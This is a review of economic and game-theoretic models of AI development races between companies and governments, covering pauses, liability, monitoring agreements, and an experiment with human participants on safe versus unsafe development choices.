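The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of firms, three, and the 40 percent risk if the government caps each company's risk. All of these are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also assumed that racing firms put half of their compute into capability research, and set the contest sensitivity to produce that share. The comparison with a common rule comes from the model itself.

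That comparison holds under many different assumptions. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still cuts it to 3.8 percent, though a racing firm's requirement falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule extends it to 84 months and the risk is 4 percent.

If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of contest sensitivity makes firms in the model choose a 50 percent research share. The same danger is spread over fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and firms have more reason to hurry through the period. With the original contest sensitivity, they race as fast as they can.

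The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. A month of delay then reduces the risk so little that firms would go at least that fast even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so their figures should be lower than the model's. But someone who believes the risk is 10 percent even at full speed can't use the model to argue that the contest causes the speed.

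It is also somewhat uncertain how much of the danger comes from the contest. Making the prize independent of speed cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is most of the reduction a common rule achieves. But keeping the contest and making each firm count the full danger of its own research also cuts the risk, to 33 percent. The race in the model is so fast only because firms both compete for the prize and ignore most of the danger they create, so a policy that weakened either cause would help.

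### Seeing a rival stop

Firms in this model choose one speed for the whole period and can't respond to what they see. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can watch each other. Both develop at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. While either continues, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

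If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the hazard has risen to the rate at which further development would increase a firm's profit if its rival's technology stayed the same. At that point neither firm would want to continue alone, so each can stop, confident that the other will see it and stop too.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, further development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, with 0.3 coming from a more valuable product and 0.5 from taking the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, so it reaches 0.8 after ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5 units of time, which is the upper bound on how long development continues. A firm whose rival had never got started would stop after about 1.9. Competition can therefore take the technology much further than a monopolist would, but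 not indefinitely. If the hazard is twice as high from the start, the upper bound falls to about 1.7.

Slow monitoring removes this bound. A firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival continues, and the danger lasts until the rival notices. If that takes too long on average, stopping first isn't worth it, and both firms could race until disaster strikes. Other outcomes are possible, including both firms stopping together.

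Fudenberg and Koh simplify the example to find out how long a delay is too long. They assume that the hazard is constant and always high enough that both firms would rather stop together. With a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, endless racing is possible if the average delay in noticing is more than 15 units of time, or 15 years if the discount rate is annual. With quicker monitoring, each firm still prefers the other to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while and pass the upper bound. When monitoring is fast, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay in noticing.

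### Trust and the speed of detection

Almost any monitoring would reveal a halt within 15 years, but the calculation assumes each firm is sure the other is rational and would stop in response. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and trust is the probability that the rival is not this type.

When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. With medium trust, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely enough to keep racing, so two rational firms will probably both stop.

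Faster detection changes the boundaries between these zones. The figures below apply Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example.

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Racing is certain if trust is below | Trust is high above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

If two firms each see an 8.3 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, an average delay of 4 puts them in the medium zone, where they could stop together. Reducing the delay to 2 or 1.25 puts them in the low zone, where they are certain to race. They reach the high zone only when the delay falls to 0.5.

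Faster detection hurts at first because it makes free-riding more attractive. Suppose both firms plan to stop today. Either one could carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes this precaution less risky and less expensive. But if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. Faster detection also helps a firm that wants to stop first, because a willing rival soon finds out and follows. Once detection is fast enough, this benefit leads firms to stop without waiting.

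When trust is high, further increases in trust quickly reduce the remaining danger. With a delay of 2 and trust of 50 percent, the probability that two willing firms still race forever is at most about 4 percent.

The trust levels in the table are low because the hazard is so high that a disaster would be expected within about one unit of time, which makes even a small chance of mutual restraint worth the risk. When the danger is moderate, firms need much more trust to stop than the table suggests. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and the delay is 2, the same formulas imply that firms are certain to race whenever trust is below about 38 percent.

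Assuming that a halt is permanent is also a strong assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Danger exists only while the leading firm's AI is above the threshold, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. Firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms can instead advance at the same rate as the threshold. At levels in between, either can happen.

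A restriction might be especially useful at those middle levels. Firms there already prefer restraint if they expect it from each other, and a public rule could create that expectation without having to make racing unprofitable. Faster safety research also favours restraint, but Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

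### When shared ruin does not deter

In both of these papers, more danger can make firms more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues instead that the danger does not affect the decision to race, however large the catastrophe.

Two players are ready to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader gets its value, V. Otherwise both players suffer a loss of D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

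leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not a player leads, so it cancels out, and leading is better whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose that deployment costs $10 billion, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1,000 billion. Leading is better than following once the AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, but the leader's expected payoff is negative until the AGI is worth $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the AGI is worth $100 billion, the leader expects to lose $130 billion but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose $200 billion as the follower. If the catastrophe becomes twice as costly, the suicide region grows, because its upper limit rises to $512.5 billion while the lower one stays at $12.5 billion.

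Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so it has a stronger reason to wait if war would be more destructive. In the AGI race, a player that waits is still exposed to the same catastrophe, caused by another player instead.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting does not change the risk, because the rival will deploy anyway with the same chance of disaster. In Gan's model, a firm that slows down removes some of the danger, because its own research was causing a third of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the rival may see the firm stop and do the same, which ends the danger. Waiting can reduce the risk in these models, so the size of the catastrophe matters again.

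A small change to Tan's example shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose that if one player waits, there is a probability q that the other waits too, in which case neither gains or loses anything. The follower's expected loss is then multiplied by (1 − q), and leading is better only if

πV − I > q(1 − π)D.

With an AGI worth $100 billion, the left side is $70 billion and the right side is q times $200 billion. The player therefore waits if q is above 35 percent, or above 17.5 percent if the catastrophe is twice as costly. The prospect of a shared catastrophe deters a player once it has some reason to think its own restraint will affect its rival, and a restriction that binds both can provide that reason.

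Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on the stage of the race. Tan's model describes the last decision, when both players have a system ready and each expects the other to use it. In the years before that, firms can watch one another and change course. Tan accepts a similar division, citing a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. A restriction imposed before anyone has a system ready to deploy is therefore more likely to deter recklessness.

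The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each player believes it is the more careful one. In the example, if a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, deploying first appears to reduce the expected cost of catastrophe by $100 billion. The player would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing to it, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to go first. Tan cites Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as companies whose leaders have justified racing this way.

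### Making the danger private again

Tan's main remedy is a cost that falls only on whoever deploys, because such a cost doesn't cancel out. The deployer's liability needs to be 2D, the combined harm to both players. In the example, a leader that would owe an extra $2,000 billion after a disaster waits until the AGI is worth $512.5 billion, the value at which deployment starts to benefit the two players combined.

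Nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Tan argues that liability can still deter developers, because they can't know in advance how bad a failure would be, and because smaller disasters, after which courts would still exist, have the same causes as the largest ones. This is reasonable for a company that fears bankruptcy. But almost no company could pay $2 trillion, and no court could make a government that deploys AGI pay.

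Sharing the prize, by contrast, reduces the reward for going first, but the follower's share would have to be very large. In the example, the suicide region disappears only when the follower receives about 49 percent of the AGI's value. With any smaller share, there is still a range of values at which a player would rather lead at a loss than follow.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes that part of the harm falls on the firm that causes it. In the model, two firms either deploy an AI product now or test it first and deploy later, and they can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. At fairly low levels of risk, competition can push both to deploy too early. As the risk rises, firms hold back too much, because each hopes to learn from the other's experience. When the risk is higher still, no firm deploys early, with or without competition.

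Premature deployment is more likely when the two firms' systems are similar. If one product proves safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits can expect to lose part of the market to a successful rival. Choi and colleagues suggest setting liability in proportion to the social harms and benefits, and regulating deployment directly if that fails. Their result that firms stop racing when the danger is great enough depends on firms being able to see a failure and withdraw the product, which is plausible for a faulty chatbot but not for an AI system that has escaped human control.

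## Models of rival governments

A government that slows its own developers has to consider how long it can do so before a rival country catches up, and how much danger the rival creates in the meantime. Gan studies both questions in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which adds a foreign follower to the takeoff model from the previous section.

### How long a leader can pause

The follower is six months behind, meaning that it can do today what the leader could do six months ago. Gan assumes that if the leader halts, the follower will take 12 months to catch up, a figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). Gan works out what would make catching up take twice as long as the six-month gap.

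The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and findings to those behind it. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped producing anything new. If G is the gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower catches up after

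T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

Suppose the follower is six months, or 100 points, behind the leader. To keep pace, it must gain 16.7 points a month. For it to catch up 12 months after the leader halts, about 13.3 of those points must come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Six months after the halt, the follower has closed 69 points, but diffusion now adds only about 4 points a month, so the last 31 points take another six months.

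The 12-month figure is a judgment. In the model, it implies that about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. That share would have to be 94 percent if the lead were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight. Nobody has measured the share. If Chinese developers rely less on American ideas than the 12-month figure implies, an American pause could not last as long.

Protecting those ideas would give the leader more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for limits on hardware, extends the pause only to 13.4 months. But the two policies may not be equally difficult, and a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about the same amount, 0.6 months.

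A leader can also slow down without stopping. It keeps its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, which in the model takes only about 0.9 percent of the leader's compute. The common rule that best served American companies in Gan's earlier model would leave 0.06 percent for capability research. Under that rule, the United States would lose its lead to a racing foreign follower after about 13.6 months.

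### Domestic rules that raise the global risk

Gan next compares several rules that bind only the leader. The follower races at full speed throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

| Rule for the leader | Global chance of catastrophe | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
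| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 25% of compute for safety, no limit on speed | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Only older models may assist AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Ceiling on risk per month | 97% | 49% | 47% |

The last two rules backfire when the follower is racing. Without the follower, the restriction to older models would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 68 percent, and the monthly ceiling would lower it to 65 percent. With the follower racing, the restriction raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent, and the ceiling raises it to 97 percent.

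This happens because a monthly ceiling allows fast progress while systems are weak and slows it when they become dangerous. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the takeoff period, so the rule causes most of its delay then. The follower keeps going and reaches the same dangerous level with less knowledge of safety. The restriction to older models has a similar effect, because going without the newest model slows research most when each new model speeds it up a great deal.

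Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period. A pause at the start puts all the delay early, while both countries' systems are still weak, and the leader ends the pause with four times as much compute. But a leader can also be too slow. If safety gets only its usual 5 percent of compute, the best share for capability research is 2.5 percent, which gives a global risk of 57 percent. Cutting that share to 0.85 percent raises the risk back to 72 percent, most of it from the follower.

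The extra danger in these calculations doesn't come from anyone speeding up, since the follower was already racing. A domestic rule could therefore increase the danger in this way even if the rival government ignored it.

The AI Futures Project, which proposed both of the rules that backfire, argues for slowing down late, because haste is most dangerous then and the AI systems of that stage could help with safety research. The group also expects an American slowdown to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Gan's model includes that effect, but the two rules still backfire. However, the AI Futures Project would relax its risk limit if China accelerated, whereas the ceiling in Gan's model stays fixed. The group also concedes that slowing down earlier, while AI is less capable, may be better if companies can't stop rivals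 from stealing or copying their models.

### Whether the first finish ends the danger

All of these figures depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The winner might, for instance, use its AI to make the loser's harmless. Gan describes this end to the danger as an assumption rather than a result.

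If the follower instead continues until it finishes too, the risk is 99 percent with no rule, 99 percent with the monthly ceiling, 97 percent with the restriction to older models and 94 percent with the 12-month pause. The ceiling and the restriction no longer increase the risk. They did so before because slowing down late let the follower enter the most dangerous stage before the leader could end the race, but now the follower goes through that stage anyway. The pause also loses most of its benefit.

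Making the follower safer helps in this case. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, the risk after a 12-month pause falls from 94 to 62 percent. If it learns at its own slower pace but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47 percent. For anyone who doubts that the winner could neutralise the loser's AI, sharing safety research therefore matters more than the exact timing of a domestic slowdown.

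### The price of an agreement

A pause by both countries can last longer than 12 months, because neither gains on the other. If the danger ends with the first finish, a joint pause of 12 months reduces the risk to 27 percent, one of 24 months to 7 percent and one of 36 months to 2.3 percent. (If both countries go on to finish, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.)

Each country would still like to cheat. In Gan's agreement game, survival is worth 1 to a country and control over the world after the race is worth another 4. Each expects half of that control unless one gets away with a *breakout*, a secret advance while the other complies. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

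| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 each would get if both held back. The values are illustrative, and Gan has no evidence for how much governments care about survival or control.

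Now suppose inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. If they find it within the response window, w, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because racing pays more than waiting, which is worth only 0.6. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−mw), so compliance is at least as good as cheating when

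e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or m ≥ 0.383/w.

At the start of the pause, the response window is the 12 months the follower needs to catch up. Deterring a breakout then requires monitoring that yields at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also reduces each country's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. The monitoring needed for deterrence reaches this limit when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, that monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement is worth.

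This kind of deterrence is weak. With the least monitoring that works, inspectors catch only about 32 percent of breakouts in time, and the rest succeed. A government still complies because it would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if successful. A government that valued control slightly more, or feared a race slightly less, would cheat and probably succeed. To make nine out of ten breakouts fail, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times as much as either country would pay for. Even with the most monitoring they would pay for, about half of breakouts at the start of the pause would succeed.

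### Why the window shrinks

Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the gap sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
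| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection. The window shrinks to its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which cooperation is possible. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from beginning.

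A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, cooperation ends in month 14.8, and if it needs two, in month 10.9. If both countries committed to doing the same amount of safety research, and inspectors checked it, cooperation would extend to month 25.5 because the pause would be safer and therefore worth more.

Countries with similar resources have less time. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original cost. This may be a serious problem for the United States and China. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. The follower in the main example does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Wang estimates that the US has seven times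 China's compute, which would give China about 14 percent of the American compute and 38 percent of the American research speed. Gan calculates results for 27 and 42 percent, where cooperation ends at month 8.0 and month 2.5. The comparison is rough, since a country's total compute is not the same as its research compute, but it suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic.

The date also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while the takeoff model gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and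 cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat is credible from the beginning, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once.

Finally, the game assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, even if it pauses for the full 36 months. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to gain a military advantage. If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat, and the agreement is easier to keep than in the game.

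### When stopping is in a country's own interest

Gan's countries need monitoring because a successful breakout pays more than cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when a government would join a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until developers can control it.)

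Two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W = 1 means the winner takes everything. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which lowers both states' payoffs by C, while a state that wins after pausing runs no such risk. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, and improves them more when σ, the uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, is low.

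Let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, it also prefers to pause when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.

If its rival races, it still prefers to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following thresholds.

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above | In between |
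|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Either outcome is stable |
| The same with more uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Either outcome is stable |
| The same with a smaller prize, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | Either outcome is stable |
| Leader has an 80% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | Leader pauses, laggard races |

For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Racing is stable too, so each state must still trust the other to pause. Above a ratio of 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Both ratios are modest for anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction. A laggard is harder to persuade, because if it has a 20 percent chance of winning when both pause, it can raise that chance to 53 percent by racing while the leader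 pauses.

In this model, however, a state that pauses can still win the race. If both states pause, one of them wins and gets superintelligence without risk. A state that pauses while an equal rival races wins about 18 percent of the time. Pausing here is more like careful development than a ban, so the thresholds don't directly apply to a moratorium under which nobody gets superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly. They point to the open letters of 2023, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but none shows that a government fears losing control more than it wants to win. Roussel and colleagues themselves think there is currently limited room for a moratorium.

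The model that Tan cites, from the American research organisation RAND, is simpler and has a similar dividing line. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose normal or accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival is therefore worthwhile when

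(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. If each country's loss from the danger is less than 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is greater than 2, they are in a coordination game, where joint caution and joint racing are both stable and each country does what it expects the other to do.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose a pace at the start and keep it over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, they earn ordinary returns from their AI. Suppose accelerating would bring a country a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent a round, caution is stable as long as it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 1. An agreement therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

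Caution may not earn more at all, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell. The condition is easier to meet if each country can punish the other by accelerating permanently. When AGI is far enough away, joint caution then only has to earn more than joint racing, which is plausible because racing is expensive. But a country can't punish an acceleration it doesn't know about, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires a way to verify what the other side is doing. Root (2026), also at RAND, extends a different model to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

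### What happens when rivals know each other's strength

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that a government can calm a race or make it more dangerous by revealing how far ahead it is, or by finding out how far behind its rival is.

Their model extends the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which safety slows a competitor down. The faster state is more likely to win, and the "decisiveness" of the race determines how much more likely. A tiny lead almost guarantees victory in a decisive race, while luck matters more in an indecisive one, so a state gains little there by neglecting safety. Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous.

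Learning a rival's capability can make governments more or less careful, depending on the size of the gap between them. If the gap is large, the laggard has little hope of winning, and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. If the gap is small, both cut safety to get ahead. In a perfectly decisive race, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins equals the gap divided by its enmity towards the rival. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 has a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster, while one ahead by 0.09 has a 10 percent chance.

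The effect of making capabilities public depends on decisiveness. In the main example, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. States that don't know their own capability are never more reckless than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the two superpowers were close, and the United States sped up its satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and have accepted a treaty instead of competing.

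The missile race of the late 1950s fits the model less well. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, but the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reliable public information, and suggest that a credible disclosure might have prevented the race. The case also shows that a state which thinks it is far behind may not give up if it has the money to catch up. The model doesn't allow for that because its capabilities are fixed.

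Decisiveness can change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their results. Once the path became clear, the United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and accepted more risk. Something similar may be happening in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype might cause needless racing, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. The route to more capable systems now looks much clearer, so publishing an exact comparison of American and Chinese models is probably riskier than when they wrote.

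### Where the models disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes they are. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In their view, the beliefs that make a race seem necessary also imply that it is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it risks a war between great powers and a loss of control. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the common argument that one side must build AGI because the other will.

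A small change to Gan's numbers would turn one game into the other. A successful breakout has a payoff of 3.2 because a single secret programme carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance were above 34 percent, the payoff would be lower than the 2.5 from cooperation, and neither country would want to cheat on a partner it trusted. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous one unrestrained programme is, and governments may disagree about this. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. If one country thinks the danger is 10 percent and the other thinks it is 50 percent, the second knows that the first still has a reason to cheat.

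The models also differ on whether restraint is worthwhile when the other country is racing. In RAND's model it never is, because one accelerating country already causes the full danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a state that pauses removes the danger if it still wins. It may therefore pause even against a racing rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the case where the loser's experiments are dangerous too. States then invest less in safety, because each benefits less from its own care. If both countries' systems are dangerous for as long as they exist, RAND's assumption is closer to the truth, though it goes too far in treating two reckless programmes as no worse than one.

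The models also differ on evenly matched rivals. In Gan's model, a small lead is harmful because it leaves less time to respond to a breakout. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, it is harmful because both sides cut corners if they know how close they are. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals can sustain a joint pause at a lower level of harm from losing control than unequal rivals can, since neither is desperate. But they also need more trust, because joint racing remains stable until that harm is much greater. A pause between equals might therefore be easier to justify to each government but harder to maintain.

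More information does not always help either. In Gan's model, every extra finding by inspectors strengthens deterrence, and only the cost of inspectors limits how many there should be. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives reason to worry about inspectors revealing that two rivals are almost level in a decisive race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race between companies, even detecting a rival's halt sooner could make racing more likely. Inspectors can avoid some of these problems if they confirm that a data centre is not training a new model but do not reveal how capable the existing models are.

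## Experiments with people, language models and role-playing games

Models of AI races make different predictions about how a developer reacts when a rival pulls ahead or holds back. Researchers have begun to test these predictions by putting people and language models into simplified races. Most of the controlled experiments involve The Anh Han of Teesside University, whose evolutionary race model supplies many of the payoffs. The experiments therefore share some of that model's assumptions and are not independent of one another.

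### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants were 28 on average, and 44 percent were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

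Participants played in pairs, each person representing a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development. As in Han's earlier model, unsafe development moved a player one and a half steps instead of one and earned more in that round. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending, which makes nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

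Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. As in the earlier model, the chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds, here up to a maximum that differed between groups.

Two players who are always safe can each expect 59 units, whatever the maximum. The table compares what people did with what two players would earn if they were always unsafe.

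| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices after the first round | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 7 |

Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't. People in the 10 percent group chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group later, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

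The setback works much like a penalty, because players risk losing everything, and the risk grows with each unsafe round. If we treat it as one, a much heavier expected penalty deterred surprisingly few people. One reason may be that a single unsafe round is often enough to win. In a nine-round race where the risk of a setback can reach 90 percent, playing one unsafe round against a rival who always plays safe carries a 10 percent risk and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured before the race by a choice between six gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices.

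### Falling behind and watching a rival

The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. Suppose that a player who is level with the rival and has just chosen safe development would have a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe next if the rival was safe too. In the fullest regression, that chance rises to about 65 percent if the rival was unsafe. Part of this effect may reflect that some pairs were reckless throughout. In a second regression that allows for such differences between pairs, the effect is about half as large and just misses statistical significance.

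The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, the effect of being behind depends on what the two players did in the previous round.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both players were safe | +34% |
| The player was safe, the rival unsafe | +8% |
| The player was unsafe, the rival safe | −16% |
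| Both players were unsafe | −19% |

After two safe choices, being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of unsafe development to about 57 percent, an effect that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The influence of the player's own last choice is clearer (p = 0.011). Players who had just chosen unsafe development were, if anything, more likely to do so again when ahead. A simpler regression, which estimates a single effect of position for all situations, shows no sign that being behind makes people less careful overall.

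Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests, which found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win. So the idea is plausible, but this experiment supports it only in part. The findings about position and the rival's last move came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed. They are also associations, because the experiment did not randomly assign players to be behind.

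### Four strategies

Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model of the game with four strategies. One is always safe and one is always unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe.

When players reliably copy whatever earns more, the model predicts sharp changes as the maximum risk rises. "Always unsafe" dominates at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the copier that starts unsafe at 60 percent, and the copier that starts safe at 90 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that the predicted shares of unsafe choices at these levels are 99, 98 and 2 percent. People's choices were far from these predictions, especially at 90 percent.

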